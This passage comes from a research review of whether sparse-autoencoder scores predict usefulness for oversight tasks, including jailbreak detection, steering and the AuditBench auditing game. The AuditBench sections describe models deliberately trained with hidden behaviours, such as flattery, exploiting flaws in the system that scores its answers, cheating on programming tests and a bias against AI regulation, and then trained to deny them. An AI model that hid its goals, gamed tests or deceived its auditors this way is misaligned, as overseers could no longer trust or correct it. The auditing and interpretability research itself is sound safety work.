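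A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the competing classifiers. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that use each latent's maximum activation across the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing classifiers used only the last token, and adding one that learned which tokens to use cut the SAEs' share to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a recurring pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but the advantage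 disappeared when they looked hard for a better baseline.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on recognising when a user wants to do harm, a task closer to everyday oversight. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts. They added jailbreaks (text designed to make a model comply) to some of the harmful requests, and wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

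An ordinary linear classifier reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs had discarded useful information. When the researchers gave the linear classifier the Gemma Scope reconstruction instead of the activation, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. Average reconstruction error doesn't reveal missing information that matters mainly for unfamiliar attacks. Kantamneni and Engels likewise warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

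This is strong evidence that an SAE is unnecessary for this detector. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because the baseline here was 0.999 and even a perfect method would have had a usefulness of only 0.001.

Marks, an Anthropic researcher who debated the results with members of the DeepMind team, raises a different objection, that even a flawless SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiments would then test whether relying on few concepts helps a classifier, and would reveal little about the quality of SAEs. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure an ideal SAE should outperform ordinary classifiers, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the possibility that it would not. The objection matters for judging SAEs, but not for choosing a detector. Someone with labelled examples should start with a linear classifier,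 which also usually beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons.

Marks thinks interpretability is more valuable when nobody has labels that isolate the problem. He considers some distinctions hard to capture in data, such as whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the human believes. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed gender from a biased profession classifier, as SCR does, but they chose the latents by inspecting them and so needed no examples that separated gender from profession. Later work weakened this case too, because deleting gendered words from the text did well on the same task. Another participant in the debate doubts that such labels will often be missing, since an overseer could put the effort into creating the data instead.

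### Changing what a model does

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers add a latent's direction to the activations, or fix the latent's firing strength at a high value, while the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The task was to make the model include each concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

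A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f} ,$$

with $S = 0$ if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores nothing. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose how strongly to steer and the other half to measure the result. They also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text.

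| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to judge or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
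| SAE, latent chosen by description | Uses the latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Uses the latent that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to classify labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the SAE on about 94% of concepts, even though all the concepts came from the SAEs' own descriptions. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to those descriptions, which often focus on individual words and miss more abstract meanings. The detection results support this, because choosing the latent with labelled examples raised its AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. However, the latents chosen this way steered no better. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score but the worst steering score in the table. A method's usefulness for detection is therefore a poor guide to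 its usefulness for changing behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that users gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired on posts with a given tag, removed latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these latents, steering scores for several forums were about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, but still below prompting.

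This shows that usable latents were being missed because their descriptions were bad, but the comparison with LoRA is less certain. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the forum tags than on those concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well. The selection also favoured concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, whereas an overseer has to deal with whatever behaviour the model has.

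Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing against prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. By the definition above, the comparison is fair, since the user can prompt the model anyway. The answer could change for a model that resists instructions, because prompting would then be much weaker.

AxBench also tests only whether a method can add a concept, while an overseer more often wants to remove something. The evidence on removal is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which suppressing latents removed knowledge of bioweapons less effectively than other methods did. In another study they cite, when labelled data were scarce, deleting latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues regard successes like the second as rather niche.

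### Discovering a hidden problem

In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model and challenge people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. Three of the four teams found the objective.

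It is hard to say how much of this success was due to SAEs. According to Marks, SAE-based techniques at first seemed to be the best for the task, but semantic search, which finds text by meaning, turned out to be a good baseline. He takes this mainly as a sign that understanding a model's training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought. Four teams are also too few for a comparison of tools, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer.

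Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or fictional documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only showed the model good denials, or KTO, which also penalised confessions. The combinations give 56 models.

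The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it listed ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted one. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. (Sheshadri and colleagues put this at about 37% when they announced the benchmark in March 2026. The paper's figures come from experiments that they reran after correcting an error in some models' training data.) The three best tools were all black-box tools, which need only the model's text:

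- **Text completion (58.0%):** the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format.
- **User sampling (53.2%):** the model writes what a user might say next.
- **Prefilling (51.6%):** the tool fixes the first words of the model's reply.

In these "scaffolded" versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs and the tool returned all the results together. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

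The SAE tool ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and collected the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model filtered out latents about grammar and tokens at which the latents had no common theme. The agent then read the descriptions of the remaining latents. This gave little overall benefit on any type of model. Two of the four other tools that use the model's internals did better: activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. Averaged over all five internal tools, success rose only from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and SFT, and fell below chat alone on the KTO models.

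The SAE's clearest success was with a document-trained model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's descriptions about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, which exposed the bias. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so the SAE improved on chat alone but was a poor substitute for the best alternatives. Since no configuration combined two extra tools, the experiment can't show whether an SAE would add anything to scaffolded text completion.

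### The tool-to-agent gap

Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with cheaper tests that involved no investigation. In one, a language model read a tool's outputs and made ten guesses. In the other, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for this gap.

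Agents often failed to use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have generated anyway.

Noisy tools also drew agents away from better strategies. One tool provided summaries of conversations in which Petri, an automated auditor, had tested the model in a range of generic scenarios. The summaries helped agents find some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and overall success fell to 30.9%. Success was even lower, at 22.3%, with steering towards honesty, because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have.

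Finally, agents saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. This clue is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the behaviour.

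These failures limit what any score computed without a user can show. Autointerp tests whether the description of a latent is accurate, but not how many irrelevant descriptions the user must read alongside it, or whether it would suggest the right question. A better test could cover some of this, for instance by asking for ten guesses from the raw outputs, which penalises both noise and clues that are hard to interpret. Even that test can't show whether an agent would choose to use the tool, or what the agent would have found by spending the time on something else. The Petri result shows that a tool can supply real evidence and still have negative usefulness.

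The size of the gap also depends on the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. A measurement of usefulness can therefore become outdated even if the method and task stay the same.

### Whether SAEs suit discovery better than detection

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. Many other methods work well for detection and steering, but few can list thousands of candidate concepts that nobody specified in advance. Errors also matter less in discovery. An animal latent that misses dogs is a bad detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis that animals matter, which researchers can then check by labelling the texts directly.

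Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers clicked, and turned descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

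Even the negative studies offer some support for this view. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a latent for question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. The researchers doubt they would have spotted this with linear classifiers alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human- and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

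Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could reveal the same flaw. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is a good reason not to credit SAEs alone. But they ran this check after the SAE had revealed the flaw, and confirming a known flaw is easier than discovering it. To compare the methods as discovery tools, researchers would have to give each one to people who had not seen the other's results.

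AuditBench comes closer to such a comparison, and the SAE contributed little there. Discovery alone is therefore not enough to make SAEs useful. One possible explanation is that the headline study could use an outcome, the number of clicks, to choose a few latents out of thousands, whereas the AuditBench tool ranked latents by how strongly they fired on generic prompts. The latents that fire most strongly on such prompts may have nothing to do with a hidden behaviour.

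An auditor who had an earlier version of the model without the problem could instead rank latents by how much more they fire in the current version. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. AuditBench did not test an SAE tool of this kind, so its results count against the SAE tool in its current form more than against Peng and colleagues' general claim.

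### Planted behaviours as a stand-in for real ones

Planted behaviours, like artificial data in clustering, provide a known answer but may not resemble real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model on narrow data, and earlier research found that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of the activations. A problem that emerges gradually from ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find.

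The ranking of the tools also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Nobody knows which type of training, if either, resembles how real hidden behaviours arise.

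The set-up may also have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They were trained on the original Llama model, before Sheshadri and colleagues planted any behaviours, so they may have had no latent for a newly learned one. All the main results come from this one base model.

The agent's task was also easier than a real audit because the agent knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has a hidden problem, and every false alarm takes time to investigate. A tool that produces many plausible suspicions could therefore do well under AuditBench's rules but be of little use in a real audit.

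## Which combinations of metrics predict usefulness

Measuring usefulness for auditing takes a lot of computing. Repeating Sheshadri and colleagues' tests for 90 SAEs would take more than 80,000 runs. Developers need scores that take less computing and predict which SAEs will be useful. No single score has proved reliable, but a combination might do better. A limited search found no study that tests a combination of scores against results on detection or auditing. The closest study tests a single score, autointerp, against results on steering.

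### Autointerp as a predictor of steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of L0. For each SAE, they averaged the autointerp scores of 100 latents. They also steered the model with those latents and rated the results by AxBench's method, using ten instructions per latent.

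They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares SAEs two at a time. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both scores and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{1+\tau}{2} .$$

Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher autointerp score also steered better in about 65% of pairs (95% confidence interval 58% to 71%), compared with 50% by chance. Kendall's $\tau$ is usually smaller than Spearman's coefficient, the more common rank correlation. For normally distributed scores, a $\tau$ of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.43.

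The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| Approximate L0 | $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | 95% interval for $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | -0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | -0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | -0.22 | 39% | -0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | -0.05 | 48% | -0.44 to 0.38 |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. The SAEs come from three language models, so differences between the models also affect the order. The relationship also varied by SAE design, from -0.20 for Gated SAEs to 0.42 for JumpReLU.

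The steering test may distort the correlation in two ways. The judge checks each steered answer for the concept given in the latent's autointerp description, so a wrong description lowers both scores and makes them agree more than they should. A vague description can make them agree less. One latent, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an autointerp score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32 out of 2. Almost any fluent sentence contains a word for an action, so a judge could find the concept whatever the latent did.

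Wang and colleagues also published enough figures for a rough test of a combination. Explained variance had a correlation of -0.195 with steering and -0.405 with autointerp, so SAEs that reconstructed activations better tended to do worse on both. L0 probably explains much of this, because a higher L0 improves reconstruction but usually makes latents harder to describe. Kendall's partial correlation estimates what explained variance ($v$) adds to a prediction of steering ($s$) once autointerp ($a$) is known:

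$$\tau_{vs \cdot a} = \frac{\tau_{vs} - \tau_{va}\,\tau_{as}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{va}^2)(1-\tau_{as}^2)}} .$$

With these figures it is -0.09, close to zero. Autointerp's correlation falls only from 0.30 to 0.24 when explained variance is known. Adding explained variance to autointerp therefore seems to help very little for steering.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Many latents steer badly however well people can describe them, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents chosen for their effect on the model's output. Their selection rule has four steps:

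1. Give the model the words "From my experience," and record the probability $p$ of its most likely next token.
2. Amplify one latent tenfold and record the new highest probability, $p'$.
3. Calculate the change in confidence, $\ln(p/p')$. If the highest probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the change is 0.92.
4. Take the latents with the largest positive and negative changes, try several sizes of subset, and keep the subset that steers best.

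The rule roughly doubled the average steering score, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 depending on the language model. The correlation with autointerp fell to 0.08, with an interval that includes zero, which means the two measures ordered only 54% of pairs the same way. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness are least related among the latents that matter most for control.

The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because two things would weaken the correlation even if autointerp were informative about the selected latents. First, the autointerp score was still averaged over an SAE's original sample, while the new steering score came from a few selected latents. Second, the rule used the steering results to pick the best of several small subsets, so part of that subset's score is due to luck.

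A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Wang and colleagues steered with only the 10% of latents that had the highest autointerp scores. The average steering score was 35% lower than with all the latents on Gemma 2 2B and 19% lower on Gemma 2 9B, but 10% higher on Qwen 2.5 3B. Someone choosing latents for steering should test their effects rather than rely on how well a language model can describe them.

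Steering is only part of oversight, however. AxBench's results suggest that a score that predicts steering may not predict detection. It may be even worse at predicting discovery, where the user doesn't yet know which concept to look for. Wang and colleagues' test also included concepts such as mathematical notation, gravitational lensing and optical communication, and making a model mention these is weak evidence that steering can stop it from deceiving someone.

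### Predicting errors and correcting them

Correcting a model's wrong answers is closer to an oversight task. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, combined several scores to find latents for this purpose. They studied two small Gemma 3 models on eight collections of multiple-choice questions and screened 81,304 candidates in three stages:

- **Prediction:** does the latent's firing predict wrong answers or low confidence?
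- **Formatting:** does its firing depend on something irrelevant, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt?
- **Direct effect:** does its direction point towards the correct answer's letter or the strongest wrong one?

This left 55 latents. The researchers changed how strongly each one fired on the question or the answer options, and did the same for random latents that were active on the same kind of text. Changing the selected latents moved the gap between the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random ones. It also corrected 0.19% of the answers that had been wrong, compared with 0.06% for the random ones.

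The screening found latents with more influence, but their influence was still too small to be of practical use. In more than 41,000 tests, the interventions corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that selects latents by prediction and direct effect but doesn't screen for formatting. When they changed latents at the last token of the prompt, the latents selected by HalluSAE moved the gap by 1.76, more than ten times as much as those selected by their own method. But HalluSAE did not correct detectably more answers, and 95.5% of its latents failed the formatting test. A large effect on the output is therefore not enough to make a latent useful. The study also can't show that the formatting test helps, because neither method corrected enough answers at that position for a clear comparison.

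### Combining internal scores in clustering

Clustering researchers have tried to predict agreement with labels from several internal scores at once. Hennig (2022), in *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods*, ran nine methods on 30 labelled data sets and measured ten separate aspects of each result, such as the gaps between clusters and the balance of their sizes. He put the ten scores on a common scale by comparing them with 200 random clusterings of the same data, then fitted a mixed-effects regression:

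$$\mathrm{ARI}_{dm} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \beta_j I_{j,dm} + u_d + \varepsilon_{dm} .$$

Here $I_{j,dm}$ is the $j$-th internal score for method $m$ on data set $d$, and $\beta_j$ is its weight. The term $u_d$ raises or lowers all nine results on a data set together, since some data sets are easier for every method, and $\varepsilon_{dm}$ is the remaining error.

Balanced cluster sizes were the strongest predictor of agreement with the labels. An increase of one standard deviation in balance was associated with a 0.088 increase in the adjusted Rand index. This may be partly because eight of the data sets had artificially balanced classes, but the effect was still significant, though weaker, without them. Clusters shaped like bell curves also agreed better with the labels. A larger maximum distance within clusters, normally a bad sign, predicted slightly better agreement, perhaps because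 this score overlaps with others in the regression.

Hennig also used another external index, the variation of information, which measures how much information two partitions do not share. With this index, only the separation between clusters was a clear predictor. A data set of 440 customers in two classes suggests why. Single linkage put one customer in a cluster alone and the other 439 together. This clustering had the best variation of information of the nine results, although its adjusted Rand index was about 0. Hennig considers the adjusted Rand index more appropriate here, but the example shows that the best combination of predictors depends on how researchers measure success.

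Hennig doubts that the formula would predict agreement well on new data, because so much depends on $u_d$, which nobody knows without labels. The equivalent problem for SAEs would be a formula that works for one language model or task but fails for another.

An earlier study looks much more encouraging. Tomasini, Borges and colleagues (2017) generated 200 two-dimensional data sets and used five internal indices to predict three external ones in *A Study on the Relationship between Internal and External Validity Indices*. The correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for k-means, and from 0.64 to 0.73 for DBSCAN on data whose groups differed in density.

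The weights in these formulas are hard to interpret. For k-means, a higher silhouette predicted a higher Jaccard index but a lower Rand index, possibly because the number of groups varied from two to five. Half of the points in each data set were random noise, and for such points, adding clusters tends to lower the Jaccard index and raise the Rand index. The formulas may therefore have predicted the number of groups as much as the quality of the clustering.

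Tomasini and colleagues also tried regression trees, which can use different weights above and below a threshold. For k-means, the trees raised the correlation with the Rand index from 0.92 to 0.97, so a combination need not be a weighted sum. They gave little or no improvement for DBSCAN. Neither Tomasini and colleagues nor Hennig reported whether their combination beat the best single index on a new kind of data, which is what a user most needs to know.

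### Whether disentanglement metrics predicted usefulness

Research on images offers a closer parallel to SAEs. Without labels, an encoder can learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers. Researchers call the list disentangled if each number tracks one property, such as an object's colour or size. They measure this by comparing the numbers with the known properties of artificial images, so disentanglement metrics are external criteria.

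In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 encoders with six methods on seven collections of images. They tested how well simple classifiers could recover the images' properties from each encoder's output. On several collections of simple shapes, five of the six disentanglement metrics correlated positively with the classifiers' accuracy. On other collections, the correlation was weaker or absent.

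The metrics did not reliably predict whether a classifier could learn from fewer examples, which was one of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement. The researchers measured this ability by dividing the classifier's accuracy with 100 training examples by its accuracy with 10,000. A 2020 follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, likewise found that disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed, and reported that the metrics differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

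Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good training settings carry over to new training runs. They picked the settings that scored best in one run, trained again with a different random seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the picked settings did at least as well.

| | Same images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
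| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

So a choice that looked good under the original conditions was hardly better than a random one when both the metric and the images changed. Conclusions about SAE scores could fail in the same way if researchers tested them only on the models and tasks that produced them.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a harder task. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and a network had to choose the missing picture from six options. The researchers trained 3,600 such networks using the outputs of 360 encoders.

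Early in training, two disentanglement metrics correlated strongly with accuracy, much more so than reconstruction error did. Both metrics hold one property of an image fixed, vary the rest, and check whether the fixed property can be identified from the encoder's numbers. Two other metrics, which check whether one number is much more informative about a property than the next most informative number, correlated only weakly with accuracy. By the end of training, reconstruction error had become the better predictor of accuracy.

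A plausible explanation is that a network trained on few examples benefits from well-organised information, while one trained on many can learn to use almost any arrangement that contains the information. "Few" is relative, since the early period covered up to 640,000 puzzles. The advantage of low reconstruction error also seemed limited to the worse half of the networks, and keeping more information made little difference once the encoder had kept enough.

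For SAEs, this suggests using reconstruction as a minimum standard and ranking those that pass by another score. Averaging the two scores would let excellent reconstruction make up for badly organised latents. van Steenkiste and colleagues did not test such a rule, and a later result complicates it. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) trained encoders on pairs of images that shared some properties. For these encoders, low reconstruction loss strongly predicted success on the same kind of puzzle, even with few examples. The best predictor can therefore change with the training method as well as the amount of data.

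### How ten metrics and 15 autoencoders can produce a false winner

Testing many scores on a few SAEs makes it easy to find a predictor that doesn't exist. Suppose researchers measure ten scores on 15 SAEs, as many as Wang and colleagues had at each level of L0, and none of the scores has any real relationship with usefulness. With 15 SAEs, $\tau$ must reach 0.39 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

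$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40 .$$

The researchers would therefore have a 40% chance of announcing a predictor. A regression on all ten scores would look even more predictive, because $q$ useless scores explain, on average, a share $q/(n-1)$ of the variation among $n$ SAEs, which here is 10/14, or 71%. The next table shows how much a larger sample helps.

| With ten useless scores | 15 SAEs | 90 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
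| Typical $\tau$ of the best score, ignoring its sign | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Share of pairs it seems to order correctly | 68% | 57% |
| Average variation explained by all ten together | 71% | 11% |

When ten scores unrelated to usefulness are used to rank 15 SAEs, the best one typically orders 68% of pairs correctly by chance, slightly more than the 65% that autointerp achieved in Wang and colleagues' study. Their overall result is still very unlikely to be a coincidence, because it comes from 90 SAEs and a single score chosen in advance.

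Testing combinations adds to the problem, since ten scores form 45 pairs. Researchers could divide the 5% significance level by the number of candidates, which raises the required $\tau$ to about 0.54 for ten scores and 15 SAEs. This stricter threshold prevents most false winners but would also reject a real predictor of moderate strength, so testing more SAEs is the better solution.

### What a sound study would need

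The unit of analysis should be the SAE, because the question is which SAE to use. A thousand latents from one SAE all come from the same training run, so they are little evidence of how another SAE would perform. Researchers should also train each design several times. In Locatello and colleagues' study, the method and its main setting together explained 59% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and random seeds accounted for the rest.

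The outcome should be the user's result with the SAE added to the methods they already have. The SAE that does best alone may add the least to those methods if it only finds what they already find. For a fixed task and user, subtracting the user's result without an SAE from each outcome doesn't change the SAEs' ranking.

Several oversight tasks are necessary because success on one may not carry over to another. A reasonable set would be detecting harmful requests that use unfamiliar jailbreaks, removing an unwanted behaviour, and discovering a planted one. Researchers could then compare a combination with the best single score as follows:

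1. Set aside one family of language models and one task.
2. Using only the remaining families and tasks, choose the best single score and fit the weights of the combination.
3. Use both to rank the SAEs for the family and task that were set aside.
4. Subtract the single score's $\tau$ from the combination's $\tau$, where each $\tau$ measures agreement with the SAEs' actual order of usefulness.
5. Repeat until every family and task has had its turn.

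If researchers chose the best single score in step 2 after seeing the final results, that score would benefit from luck that the combination did not have. They should add scores to the combination one at a time and keep only those that improve the ranking on new families and tasks.

The comparison should also include a simple formula based on L0 and the number of latents. Otherwise an SAE score could succeed just by tracking L0, as the Ratkowsky–Lance index did by tracking the number of groups. Chanin's audit gives some guidance on which scores to include, but it did not test usefulness for oversight.

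However many SAEs the researchers train, the number of model families limits how general the conclusion can be. If a useless extra score has an even chance of improving the ranking for each family, it will improve the ranking for every family one time in 16 with four families, and one time in 64 with six.

Noise can also hide a real predictor. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true values of a score and of usefulness, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of variation in the two measurements that are not noise, the observed correlation is about

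$$r = \rho \sqrt{R_x R_y} .$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, $R_x = 0.5$ and $R_y = 0.8$, the observed correlation is only 0.38. Auditing results are especially noisy because each run ends in either success or failure. If an agent succeeds in 40% of independent runs, the standard error of that rate is 4.9 percentage points with 100 runs and 1.6 points with 896 runs, the number used in AuditBench.

Even steering is slow to measure. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours per SAE with two GPUs, or about 1,600 hours in all. A practical compromise would be to run the fast scores on many SAEs, choose perhaps 30 whose scores differ widely, and audit only those.

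### Comparing the candidate combinations

In the table below, a combination would count as "tested" if a study had compared it with the best single metric in it as a predictor of which SAEs are useful for an oversight task, but none qualifies. "Partly tested" means that researchers have measured some of the relationships involved or used some of the scores to choose latents. "Conjecture" means that there are reasons to expect the combination to work but no such test. These labels are subject to the same limits as the search they are based on.

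| Combination | Task it might predict | Status | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp and explained variance | Steering | Partly tested | Explained variance added almost nothing across 90 SAEs |
| Causal effect and description quality | Steering and correcting errors | Partly tested | Choosing latents by effect improved steering, while choosing them by autointerp usually made it worse |
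| Reconstruction and probing | Detection on unfamiliar text | Conjecture | One checks how much information the SAE keeps, the other whether a few latents hold the relevant part |
| Margin over a random baseline and consistency | Discovery | Conjecture | Together they could rule out scores due to chance or to one lucky training run |

Reconstruction and probing measure different things. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for deceptive text and (0, 1) for poetry. One SAE reconstructs these as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have one active latent per input and the same average error, but a detector that reports deception when the first coordinate exceeds 0.6 works only with the second SAE. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can have equal error and equal L0 while each is better for a different task. Probing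 can supply the missing information about a task, but only for labeled concepts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), the best SAEs kept 90% and 93% of the classification performance of two image models, which had AUCs of about 0.91. A baseline with random weights had explained variance in a similar range, but its AUC was between 0.61 and 0.65. The researchers chose their preferred SAEs with a combined ranking of classification performance and how consistently each latent responded to one concept. This is a sensible way to choose an SAE, but it can't show that the combination predicts usefulness, because classification performance is both part of the score and the outcome to be predicted. Using probing to predict detection on similar text would create the same problem for language models, so the detection task should involve new kinds of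 text or new attacks.

**Margin over a random baseline** changes a ranking only when the SAEs have different baselines. Suppose two SAEs score 0.80 and 0.75 on probing. If random versions of both score 0.70, the margins are 0.10 and 0.05, and the order stays the same. If the first SAE has a much larger dictionary and its random version scores 0.78, its margin falls to 0.02, and the second SAE ranks first with 0.05. The margin is therefore most useful for comparing SAEs of different sizes or sparsity.

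Consistency can help someone choose a design, but it helps less in choosing between two runs of the same design, since both runs share the same score. Averaging over all latents could also hide low consistency among the rare latents that an audit may need.

**Causal effect and description quality** are the combination with the most direct evidence, and the reason for combining them depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' study, one latent for the symbol "pi" had a perfect autointerp score and a steering score of zero. It would be useless for steering, but its description could still help an auditor notice what a text is about. A latent with a strong effect and a vague description would help the auditor little, though an engineer might use it to change the model's behaviour.

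Researchers could test this combination by choosing three equal-sized sets of latents, one by effect alone, one by description alone and one by both, then giving each set to a separate group of auditing agents. For the steering part, someone who hasn't seen the autointerp descriptions should write the target concepts. Otherwise a vague description could again make a latent look more useful than it is.
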